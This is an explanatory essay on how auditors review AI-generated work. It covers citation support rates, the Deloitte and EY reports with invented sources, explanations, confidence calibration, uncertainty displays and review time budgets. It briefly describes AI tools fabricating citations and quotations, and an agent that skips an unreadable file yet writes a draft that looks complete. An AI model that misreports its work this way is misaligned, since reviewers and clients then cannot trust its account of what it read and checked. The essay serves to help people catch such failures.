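Invented sources seem to be fairly rare in published work, though they get the most publicity. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) estimated that about 0.14% of the references in 50 survey papers on LLMs were fabricated. Its first version reported 17% because of errors in extracting and classifying the citations. The problem is growing, however. A *Lancet* study cited in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Authors had a chance to remove the fakes from all these papers, so an AI tool's unchecked output could be considerably worse.

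Real sources that don't support the statement are much more common. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC, 2026) tested 14 models on researching questions on the web and writing cited reports. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, and its sources supported 48% of its claims.

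When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked, so a reviewer who spot-checked only whether they opened would have missed the decline.

These scores may be too harsh. An AI judge decided whether each claim had support and failed any claim it was uncertain about. A citation at the end of a passage also counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. And the tools searched the open web, whereas an audit tool often works from a fixed set of client documents.

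In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models relevant sections from four medical guidelines and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. The quotations were meant to let a busy clinician check each claim on the spot without opening the guideline. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

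Claude Opus 5 fell short mostly because it quoted too little. Its quotations supported at least part of nearly every claim, and when Zhang and colleagues searched the same sections for better quotations, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%. An audit tool might write that the bank waived a breach until March in return for a £50,000 fee, but quote only "the Bank agrees to waive the breach". The date and the fee may be correct, but the reviewer has to open the letter to find out. With the models' original quotations, a reviewer checking twenty claims would have to look beyond the quotation for about four of them with the best model and about thirteen with Claude Opus 5.

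Citation scores vary a lot with the task and the scoring method. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and a newer one on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. If a vendor claims "94% citation accuracy", a firm should ask what counted as accurate. If a citation counted as accurate because its link worked, the figure is little help in estimating how much checking is left for the reviewer.

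Citing an exact passage helps only if the reviewer reads it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real legal citations and asked AI models whether the cited text still supported the statement. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma swapped in a different case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. They tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. A hurried auditor could easily make the same mistake with a lease, where neighbouring clauses may all be about rent.

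None of these experiments used audit files. A firm can run its own test by taking a few hundred cited statements from a tool's output and having people record whether the cited passage fully supports each one. The same people should also read the source documents for anything missing, because a test that checks only the citations would give the July summary a perfect score.

### Two published failures

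Deloitte and EY have each published a report with citations that nobody can have checked properly. Neither report was an audit, although Deloitte's contract called its work an "independent assurance review".

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system it uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations, such as looking for work. Deloitte's report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a quote that wasn't in the court judgment it cited. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee, according to the Associated Press article *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025).

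Deloitte explained in a letter, later released by the Department of Finance (2025), that its team had used generative AI at the end of the job to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff had training on checking AI output against sources, and they reviewed this output but missed some of the errors.

One bad citation was harder to spot than the rest because it pointed to a real article, by the academic Terry Carney. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released correspondence in which a journalist asked about the citation. Deloitte had given the article the wrong title and used it to support a point about software architecture. According to the journalist, the article argued against placing excessive conditions on welfare. Anyone who looked up the journal, volume and page would have found a genuine article, and would have had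 to read it to see the problem.

Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect its findings. That may be true, since much of the work was an analysis of computer code, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations complained that the errors risked undermining the credibility of the whole report. The department also said Deloitte hadn't told it that AI had caused the errors. It had agreed to a different use of AI, a tool for analysing the code. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October, admitting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) needed further corrections in February 2026.

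Errors that AI introduces while formatting footnotes probably get through because the task seems too trivial to need a second review. A firm should treat any AI edit to a finished document as new output, even if the edit was only meant to tidy it. For citations, software can compare the source list before and after the edit and flag every entry whose author, title or page number changed.

EY Canada published a report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes in 2025. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined it in 2026 and found invented sources, broken links and statistics attributed to the wrong source. GPTZero sells a tool for finding fake citations, so it had an interest in the result, but its examples are easy to check. GPTZero counted 16 hallucinated citations out of 27, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. Information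 Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors* gives a figure of over 70%, which includes citations with other mistakes. EY withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how it came to be published.

A reviewer could have caught one of the errors without opening any source. The executive summary valued the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and said that 30% to 50% of them go unused. Six pages later, the report gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. It credited the second figure to a McKinsey study that doesn't exist. GPTZero found the same fake reference in a blog post from six months earlier, so someone else may have invented it. A reviewer who searched for the study could have found that post and wrongly taken it as confirmation.

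### When explanations help

A tool can also explain how it reached a conclusion. The FRC suggests this as a way to stop auditors misinterpreting output, for example by showing the tool's chain of thought and the information it considered. It is less clear whether explanations help people catch errors.

Early evidence was discouraging. In a 2021 experiment that Park and colleagues cite, Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

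Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from it. If checking an explanation is nearly as much work as doing the task, people don't bother, and the explanation only makes the answer look well founded. In their maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong routes from the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made the route easy to check. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, because people could already check the route themselves.

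In a newer experiment with 308 participants, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that an LLM's explanations made people rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the LLM also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. The sources and contradictions gave them something to check, but they were answering factual questions and did not have an audit file to review.

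Suppose a tool concludes that a client kept its covenant to hold debt below 3.0 times earnings. It could explain this in two ways:

1. "The client has strong earnings and a cautious borrowing policy, and remained comfortably within its limit."
2. "Debt of £27 million (note 14) divided by earnings of £10 million (income statement) is 2.7, below the limit of 3.0 (clause 8)."

The first explanation sounds sensible but gives the reviewer nothing to check. With the second, they can look up three numbers and do one division in a couple of minutes, whereas working through the agreement might take an hour. But even the second explanation speeds up only part of the review. If leases count as debt under the agreement and the client has £4 million of them, the true ratio is 3.1 and the client has broken its covenant. The reviewer has to read the agreement's definition of debt to catch this, so a better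 tool would quote that definition next to the calculation.

Some conclusions, such as whether a bank has set aside enough for bad loans, are hard to check. A page of fluent reasoning in favour of the bank's figure will mostly just persuade the reviewer. Park and colleagues point to an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the tool offers evidence for and against several possibilities and leaves the recommendation to the person. For the loans, it might list reasons to think the bank's estimate is too low next to reasons to think it is about right. This takes the reviewer longer than approving a recommendation, so it makes most sense for the few judgements that matter most.

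### What else the reviewer needs

Citations and explanations cover what is in the output, but a reviewer also needs to know how the tool produced it. Some of the best evidence on this comes from the second half of the shopping-chatbot study, in which Park and colleagues spent about an hour interviewing each of four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail. The evaluators looked through records from the student audits, wrote down what they wanted to know, and then tried to find the answers on a dashboard that summarised the results.

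The dashboard showed reviewers how often attacks had succeeded and where, and let them open the conversations behind each figure. They needed more information before they could act, including who had taken part in the audit and what a broad label such as "safety" covered. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack after a fix, "to reproduce the same conditions". Reviewers also had questions about the AI agents that had helped with the audit, such as when their attack strategies were last updated. One said the job had changed from attacking systems to managing the agents that attack them.

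The people interviewed disagreed about what to look at first. One started with the most common type of failure, another with the most severe, and a third with privacy, fairness and policy problems because her team would escalate those however rare they were. A firm should therefore be wary of a screen that shows reviewers only the tool's own top five issues. Four interviews in one industry can't show which information improves decisions, but the questions would be reasonable to ask about any AI-assisted audit.

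For a loan covenant, the reviewer might need the following alongside the draft:

| Evidence | Example | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | The loan agreement, but not the May amendment | The tool worked from an outdated limit |
| Steps taken | Extracted the limit, took debt from note 14, divided by earnings | The tool never looked up how the agreement defines debt |
| Tool version | A new model since last year's audit | A change in the results may come from the tool |
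| Conflicting evidence | A board minute that mentions "covenant discussions with the bank" | The client may be closer to a breach than it appears |
| Work not done | The tool couldn't read a scanned letter from the bank | The letter may contain a waiver or a warning |

The version matters most when an auditor compares one year with another. Suppose a tool flagged 40 of a client's contracts last year and flags 15 this year. The client may have simplified its contracts, or the new model may be worse at finding refund clauses. To find out, the auditor can run last year's contracts through the new version. If it flags about 40 again, the client's contracts have probably changed, but if it flags only 15, the drop probably comes from the change in the tool. This test requires last year's prompts and settings as well as the contracts, which is one reason Park and colleagues want audit records to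 preserve the whole process.

An LLM asked for a conclusion tends to produce a tidy one, which can easily hide conflicting evidence by accident. A firm can prompt the tool to search separately for evidence against its conclusion. Park and colleagues' dashboard showed the AI Detector's verdict next to the human's when they disagreed, so that a later reader could look into the difference. The board minute in the table should likewise appear next to the conclusion, even if it turns out to be about something harmless.

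Reviewers most easily overlook work that the agent didn't do. An agent that can't open a file may carry on without it and write a draft that looks finished. A firm can tell the agent to report such obstacles, for example with the instruction "list every document you could not read".

It would be safer to check this with ordinary software than to depend on the agent. The software can compare the files the agent should have read with the files it opened. If the client supplied twelve sets of minutes and the agent opened eleven, the screen should show "11 of 12 read" above the summary, with the name of the unopened file. Opening a file doesn't prove that the agent took in all of it, so the software should also count the pages that yielded text. If a forty-page scan yields no text, a person needs to read it.

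All this evidence could easily overwhelm the reviewer. A complete log of an agent's work might run to hundreds of pages, and few people will read that on a deadline. In the FRC's examples, the audit file contains a short record of how the team used the tool, and the firm keeps the remaining documentation centrally. Central storage is sensible for test results and system design. But the missing file and the conflicting board minute concern this client, so the reviewer should see them before reading the conclusion.

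## Showing how uncertain the AI output is

Even with the evidence next to the draft, a reviewer has to decide which parts to check first. Many tools attach a confidence score, such as "87%", to help with this. But a single score can combine two kinds of uncertainty that require different work from the reviewer.

Suppose a bank has set aside £10 million for loans that its borrowers may not repay. An AI tool reads a scanned schedule, reports £24 million of overdue loans and estimates that the bank will lose £12 million. The tool may have misread the scan, and the overdue loans may actually total £42 million. The reviewer can check that by opening the schedule. But even if the tool read the schedule correctly, its loss estimate is still uncertain because no one knows how many borrowers will default next year. Accountants call this measurement uncertainty. Losses might be £9 million if unemployment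 stays low and £17 million if it rises.

| | Uncertain reading | Uncertain matter |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the scan say £24 million or £42 million? | How many borrowers will default? |
| What the reviewer should do | Open the source, correct the figure and rerun whatever used it | Test the assumptions, work out a range, ask a specialist if necessary |
| What could reduce the uncertainty | A clearer copy, or another document with the same figure | Sometimes later events, such as repayments after the year end |
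| What the tool should show | A flag on the figure, with a link to the page | A range, with the assumption that matters most |

If the tool shows only "60% confident" next to its £12 million estimate of loan losses, the reviewer may spend an hour rereading loan schedules when the uncertainty is about unemployment. Or they may let a misread figure through because they assume the low confidence reflects the usual uncertainty in loan losses.

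A range isn't enough on its own either. The bank's £10 million falls within the range of £9 million to £17 million, but near the bottom, so the auditor should ask why the bank expects unemployment to stay low. The range is also £8 million wide. If £2 million is material, that is four times the material amount, and readers of the accounts may need to know about it.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question from uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. They suggest that a model should look things up or get more training when it lacks knowledge, and decline to answer when the question is ambiguous. An auditor can't decline to answer on a loan-loss estimate, because the accounts need a figure and the auditor has to judge it.

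### Adaptive tools and uncertain estimates

Ulla and Commerford tested how people use an algorithm's advice when the matter itself is uncertain. In the first experiment in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years' experience examined an oil and gas company's patent. The company had reduced the patent's value by $13.2 million. The audit firm's valuation system forecast slower revenue growth, which implied a further loss of $10.5 million.

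Some auditors read that the system's algorithms learned and improved over time, while others read that the algorithms were fixed. Both groups read that the firm had tested and approved the system. The experiment also varied the uncertainty about future gas prices, which affected the patent's revenue. In one version, the four price forecasts fluctuated and diverged, while in the other they followed smoother paths. The average forecast for each year was the same in both versions.

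| Future gas prices | Average adjustment, learning algorithm | Average adjustment, fixed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| More uncertain | $6.59m | $4.97m |
| Less uncertain | $5.74m | $6.73m |

When prices were more uncertain, auditors proposed adjustments about a third larger if the evidence came from a learning algorithm. This result is fairly weak, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.06. The overall pattern has a one-tailed p-value of 0.04, which would be about 0.09 on the more usual two-tailed test.

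In the second experiment, 145 people with business degrees estimated the patent's value themselves, saw a system's estimate that was always 20% lower, and could then revise their own. Ulla and Commerford measured the weight they gave to the advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − system's estimate)

Someone who starts at $10 million, sees $8 million and settles on $8.5 million has moved 75% of the way to the figure they saw, which is a weight of 0.75. With more uncertain prices, the average weight was 0.75 for the learning algorithm and 0.63 for the fixed one. With less uncertain prices, it was 0.62 for the learning algorithm and 0.64 for the fixed one.

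In both experiments, people preferred learning algorithms when uncertainty was high, but for different reasons. In the first, uncertainty seemed to put auditors off the fixed algorithm, while in the second it drew people towards the learning one.

Neither experiment shows that the preference is wise. An algorithm that learns may still be very bad at forecasting gas prices ten years ahead. A firm would do better to show auditors how far a system's past estimates were from what happened than to tell them that the system is adaptive.

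### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of outputs that prove right. Suppose a tool assigns 90% confidence to 200 outputs and 150 of them (75%) are right. The label overstates the tool's accuracy by 15 points. If 180 were right, the label would be well calibrated, but the reviewer still wouldn't know which 20 were wrong.

The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts outputs into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

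ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − confidence|

where n is the number of outputs in a group, N is the total number, and Σ means adding up the groups. Suppose the same tool also marks 300 outputs as 60% confident, and 195 of those (65%) are right. The gaps are 15 points and 5 points, so ECE is (200 ÷ 500) × 15 + (300 ÷ 500) × 5, or 9 points.

A good ECE can hide a class of items on which the tool does badly. In this example, the tool marks all 1,000 contract summaries as 90% confident:

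| Type of contract | Summaries | Right | Accuracy | Label overstates by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 900 | 846 | 94% | −4 points |
| With side agreements | 100 | 54 | 54% | 36 points |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 points |

The ECE is zero even though nearly half of the errors are in a tenth of the contracts, and a reviewer who trusts the label has no reason to check those contracts first. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's escalation tests, GPT-5-mini's implied confidence was also about right on average but far off on some loan cases. Performance varies across accounting tasks too. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a vendor's test in which most models did very well on questions about accounting standards but much worse at creating structured records. A firm should therefore measure calibration separately for each type of item.

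Checking whether a tool's confidence labels are accurate requires enough items of each type. If a tool marks 25 side-agreement summaries as 90% confident and only 20 are right, the label may be too high, but a perfectly calibrated tool would get 20 or fewer right about one time in ten.

The example also shows that a tool can achieve perfect calibration by giving every output the same score. To measure whether scores separate right outputs from wrong ones, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use. It may be more useful for audit review, at least when a reviewer has time to check only 20 of 200 summaries and mainly needs the wrong ones to be near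 the top of the review list.

### Where the scores come from

Firms can't usually look up a model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any. A firm that buys a tool should at least find out which of four methods produces its scores.

**Model probabilities.** An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Software can combine these probabilities into a score, but the score measures how likely the wording was, not whether the statement is true. In a puzzle task from *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), the token probabilities averaged 97%, while the AI chose the right piece only 53% of the time.

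The score also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five small models had already given and measured the token probabilities of those answers after different prompts. The average rose from 15% after a bare question to 73% after the prompt that had produced the answer. A vendor could therefore raise or lower a tool's score without changing its answers.

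A tool can ask the model how sure it is, but small models' answers are unreliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request, though *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that it changed less in larger models.

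Asking the model to spread its belief over several possible answers seems to work better. When Poelitz and colleagues did this in the puzzle task, calibration error was 15 points, compared with 44 for the token probabilities. The AUROC was still only 0.65. An audit tool could divide 100% between three possible end dates for a lease, which would also show the reviewer the alternatives.

But this signal did not reflect an important source of error. Vaguer instructions made the models less certain, as they should, but adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% and barely changed the models' stated uncertainty. In an audit, the equivalent might be a folder with two nearly identical loan agreements, only one of which is in force.

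**Agreement across repeated runs.** A tool can answer the same question several times and measure how often the answers match. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took the most common answer and averaged the confidence the model stated in the runs that gave it. Calibration error was about 18 points on material like the model's training data and 31 on unfamiliar material. Extra training reduced these to 10 and 18. A client's unusual contracts are unfamiliar material, so calibration is likely to be worse on them than in a vendor's demonstration.

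Agreement between runs also can't reveal an error they all share. If nobody uploads the May amendment to a loan agreement, every run may report the old debt limit.

A second model can score the first model's answer. This helps because chat models tend to be more confident in an answer they gave themselves than in the same answer from a user. But when Kim and Kang had models rate answers supplied to them, the ratings barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Those were small models working on general questions without source documents, so a strong model given the contract may do much better.

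None of these methods is reliable enough to use untested. Kim and Kang's evidence doesn't establish which of the first two is better, because in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set, which one did better depended on the prompt used to measure the token probabilities.

### What accountants did with the scores

The best field evidence on confidence scores in accounting comes from Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used AI accounting software. The software sorted transactions into categories, with a score for how certain it was of each classification, according to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*

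Experienced accountants stepped in more often than junior ones when the confidence score was low. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that juniors were more likely to accept a suggestion even if the software had flagged it as uncertain. Choi and Xie, quoted by CFO Dive, write more cautiously that less experienced accountants may accept uncertain suggestions or may use the software's suggestions too little. None of these accounts gives how often either group stepped in, so the difference could be small or large. Some interventions may also have replaced a correct category with a wrong one, so stepping in more often does not necessarily mean being right more often.

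MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants in general tended to follow the software on uncertain transactions, even when it suggested diverging categories. Errors can enter the books this way, but the finding doesn't show how many did. Of the accountants surveyed, 62% were worried about errors.

In the study's main results, accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. Their clients' ledgers also used 12% more accounts to categorise transactions, which Choi and Xie treat as a sign of better reporting. More detail is useful, but a detailed ledger can still have transactions in the wrong accounts. Accountants who chose to use AI may also have been more efficient to begin with.

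A randomised experiment can deal with that last problem. In their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), Choi and Xie planned to compare 50 accountants with AI to 50 without, and to survey 200 more. In a pilot, participants with AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper. So the software may well reduce errors overall while juniors still accept many of the errors it makes when its output is uncertain.

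According to the same post, more experienced accountants used AI slightly more for categorising transactions and slightly less for accruals, which record income and costs in the period they belong to, regardless of when the cash moves. Accruals often require estimates, so these accountants may have been avoiding AI for work where the matter itself is uncertain. Audit work involves more of this uncertainty than bookkeeping, where a receipt often settles the question.

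### Five ways to show uncertainty

A tool that isn't sure when a lease ends could tell the reviewer in several ways:

| Display | Example | What the reviewer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Ends 2031. Confidence 72%." | Why the score is 72%, and what to check |
| Band | "Ends 2031. Medium confidence." | The same, and how close the case was to "low" |
| Highlighted passage | "2031" appears in red | Whether the words that aren't red are right |
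| Statement of what is missing | "Page 9 did not scan. It may contain an option to extend." | What page 9 says |
| No answer | "End date: not assessed." | The end date |

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty with showing none. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw uncertain words shaded red.

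Shading made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because the unshaded words looked as if they had been checked. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided, perhaps because studying the scores felt like checking. The single score reduced people's confidence in their own answers but didn't make them agree with the AI more. No display reliably improved accuracy, though the questions may have been too hard for any display to help.

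Numeric confidence scores did no better in an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described by Poelitz and colleagues. People followed high-confidence advice more than low-confidence advice, but their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. Similarly, a low score on a property valuation is of little use to a junior auditor who can't value property. The evidence for bands is slightly more encouraging, as Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which ranked categories helped people adjust their use of a model.

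In another study that Poelitz and colleagues summarise, Rechkemmer and Yin found that people may pay more attention to a record of past accuracy than to stated confidence. Instead of "90% confident", a screen could show "150 of the last 200 summaries with this score were right".

The puzzle study gives the strongest evidence that a warning in words can help. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves in which an AI had placed a piece the participants couldn't see, and asked whether they would accept each move. With only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. With a precise description of the piece and an expression of doubt on the wrong moves, they accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

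But the researchers knew which moves were wrong and put the warnings there. When they placed the same warnings using the AI's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, people's decisions did not improve. Putting a warning in the right place matters much more than how it is worded.

When ordinary software can establish that something is missing, such as when a page yields no text, telling the reviewer what is missing avoids part of this problem. It doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors, and it shows the reviewer where to look. None of these experiments tested that kind of statement directly, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining an AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the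 AI. It didn't measure whether they checked anything, which is what a reviewer needs to do when page 9 hasn't been read.

Withholding an AI's answer can itself lead people to make mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing problems, who could each have up to three conditions. When the AI was wrong about a condition, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction. Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. This restored some of the lost accuracy, but those clinicians failed to give needed treatment more often than clinicians who had no AI.

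The participants had all ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong. An auditor could do the same if a tool leaves the "refund clause" field blank. The tool would be safer if it displayed "not assessed, read clauses 10 to 14" and required an answer from the reviewer before the workpaper could go any further.

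### When a high score replaces the check

Low confidence scores are useful for deciding where to start. Suppose a tool gives 100 of 1,000 outputs a low score, and 30 of those are wrong. Of the other 900, 45 are wrong. The error rate is six times as high among the low-scoring outputs (30% compared with 5%). But if the firm checks only the low-scoring outputs, nobody looks at 45 of the 75 errors.

Accounting Today's *AI in accounting* describes a firm whose cash-flow tool categorises tens of thousands of transactions and gives each a confidence score. People look more closely at those with especially low scores. They leave correct entries unchanged, and the tool learns from that. But entries nobody checked also stay unchanged. Unless the software records which entries people checked, a mistake with a high score can become a training example and lead the next version to score the same mistake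 even higher.

A low score can trigger a review, but a high score shouldn't cancel one that the firm requires for another reason, such as the size of the contract. The firm could reasonably reduce its other checks on high-scoring items once it has measured calibration for that type of item with the current version of the tool. It should still check some of them at random, because an update could change what the scores mean.

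Lowering every confidence score to be cautious isn't a good alternative. In the experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people used an AI less when it understated its confidence, so it improved their accuracy less. An auditor who sees "55%" on summaries that are nearly always right will soon ignore the number, even when a summary really is that uncertain.

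The confidence score should also stay next to the specific finding it describes. For example, a tool might give a 97% confidence score to its reading that clause 8 of a loan agreement limits debt to 3.0 times earnings. If the screen shows "97%" next to "covenant met", the reviewer may take it as the probability that the client complied with the covenant, and may even cite it in the workpaper as a reason for the conclusion. The score applies only to the tool's reading of the clause, so someone still has to examine the evidence for compliance, which is the loan agreement, its amendments and the client's debt and earnings.

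## Time for review and the order of judgement

Even a well-designed screen is little use to a reviewer who has no time to read it. A firm can manage review time with timeboxes, which set a minimum, a maximum or a budget for a review. It can also have the reviewer form a view before the AI's answer appears.

### Minimums, maximums and budgets

| Timebox | What it prevents | How people get round it |
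|---|---|---|
| Minimum before the reviewer can approve | Approval on sight | Opening the item and answering email until the button works |
| Maximum, after which the item goes to someone else | One hard item using up the afternoon, or sitting unanswered | Approving just before the limit, or letting awkward items run out |
| Budget for the whole queue | A firm promising more review than its staff can do | Rushing the last items, or working in the evening without recording the hours |

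A minimum review time should depend on what the reviewer has to read. Twenty seconds may be enough for a single date, while a lease needs several minutes. The minimum should also be well below the time a careful review takes, because some staff will treat it as the expected time.

A maximum review time helps with items that stall. For example, if a reviewer can't tell whether a side letter changes the date of a sale, the software could pass the question and the reviewer's notes to a manager after 20 minutes. Some reviewers will approve an item just before the limit to avoid looking slow, so managers have to treat escalation as ordinary. Reviewers will be less tempted to let difficult items expire if they must write a short note of what they have already checked.

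Unrecorded evening work does the most lasting damage to a budget because it makes the budget look adequate. The reviews may be good, but the firm will probably set the budget too low again next year.

An expired timebox must never count as approval. Software that approves an item after 24 hours of silence keeps the audit moving, but it approves items whose reviewers were too busy to look at them. The item should stay "not reviewed", and the team should be unable to rely on it until someone decides. If nobody can decide before the deadline, the team has to do the work without the tool or sign the opinion later. Reaching the minimum review time isn't approval either, and should only unlock the approval button.

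### When the queue is too long

Suppose a tool flags 200 items in a week, and a careful review takes six minutes on average. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours. If the only qualified reviewer has five hours free, each item gets 90 seconds.

Some items may also take much longer than the average. If 190 items take five minutes each and the other ten take 25, the total is still 20 hours, but a six-minute limit per item would send all ten hard items to a manager, who would need about four hours to review them.

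The firm can narrow its triggers to flag only the 50 riskiest items, which would take five hours to review. It can also find another 15 hours of qualified reviewers' time, or use the tool for less of the work so there is less output to check. Each option has an obvious drawback, and somebody has to decide which one to accept. If nobody does, the reviewer will probably spend only 90 seconds on each item.

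Giving every item a short review is the worst option, though not always because it catches the fewest errors. Suppose 20 of the 200 items are wrong, and that a full review catches 70% of errors while a 90-second one catches 20%. Short reviews of everything catch four errors. Full reviews of the 50 riskiest items catch seven if those items include half the errors. But full reviews of 50 items chosen at random would catch 3.5 on average, slightly fewer than the short reviews.

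Even then, silently shortening all 200 reviews does more harm than doing 50 in full. The file lists 200 completed reviews, so the partner relies on all of them, and the central team continues to assume that reviewers catch 70% of the tool's errors. With 50 full reviews, everyone can see that the other 150 items have not been reviewed, and the team can test those another way.

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported an extreme case, in which doctors at the American health insurer signed off more than 300,000 denials of payment in two months, after software had picked out the claims. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At six minutes each, they would have taken 30,000 hours. Cigna disputed the reporting.

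### What auditors do when time is short

Long before AI, some auditors signed for work they hadn't done, which researchers call premature or false sign-off. In *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, a survey from when eight large firms dominated auditing, 85% of 409 staff said they did this rarely, very rarely or never. The most common reasons were that the step seemed inessential and that time was short. Senior staff seemed the most likely to do it, usually because they considered the risk low.

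Auditors may not admit to premature sign-offs when asked directly, so Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing (1997) used a randomised response method in *A comparative examination of auditor premature sign-offs*. Chance affects which question each person answers, so nobody can tell what any individual admitted, but researchers can still estimate the average. They estimated almost ten premature sign-offs per auditor per year, significantly more than auditors reported when asked directly. The two studies may not conflict, since an auditor who signs off thousands of steps a year could honestly describe ten as rare.

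These studies are old, but the reasons people gave for false sign-off are worrying for AI review, because checking a tool that is right 98% of the time will often seem unnecessary and skipping the check will often seem low-risk. *The organizational response to the discovery of false sign-off* cites earlier research suggesting that the practice persists partly because firms don't discourage it enough when they discover it.

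In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round they had a time limit for half of the images. They relied more on the AI's estimates when time was limited, and the difference was statistically significant. About 7% of the time, an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

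An earlier report of the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), gives the average distance from the true percentage:

| | No time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| With AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

Experts who used AI under time pressure were more accurate than experts who worked without AI or time pressure. Practice may explain some of the difference, because everyone was seeing the images for the second time when they had the AI's help. Relying more on an AI can still be reasonable when time is short and the AI is good. The danger for an audit is that reviewers rely on the tool most in the busiest weeks, when nobody else has time to catch its errors.

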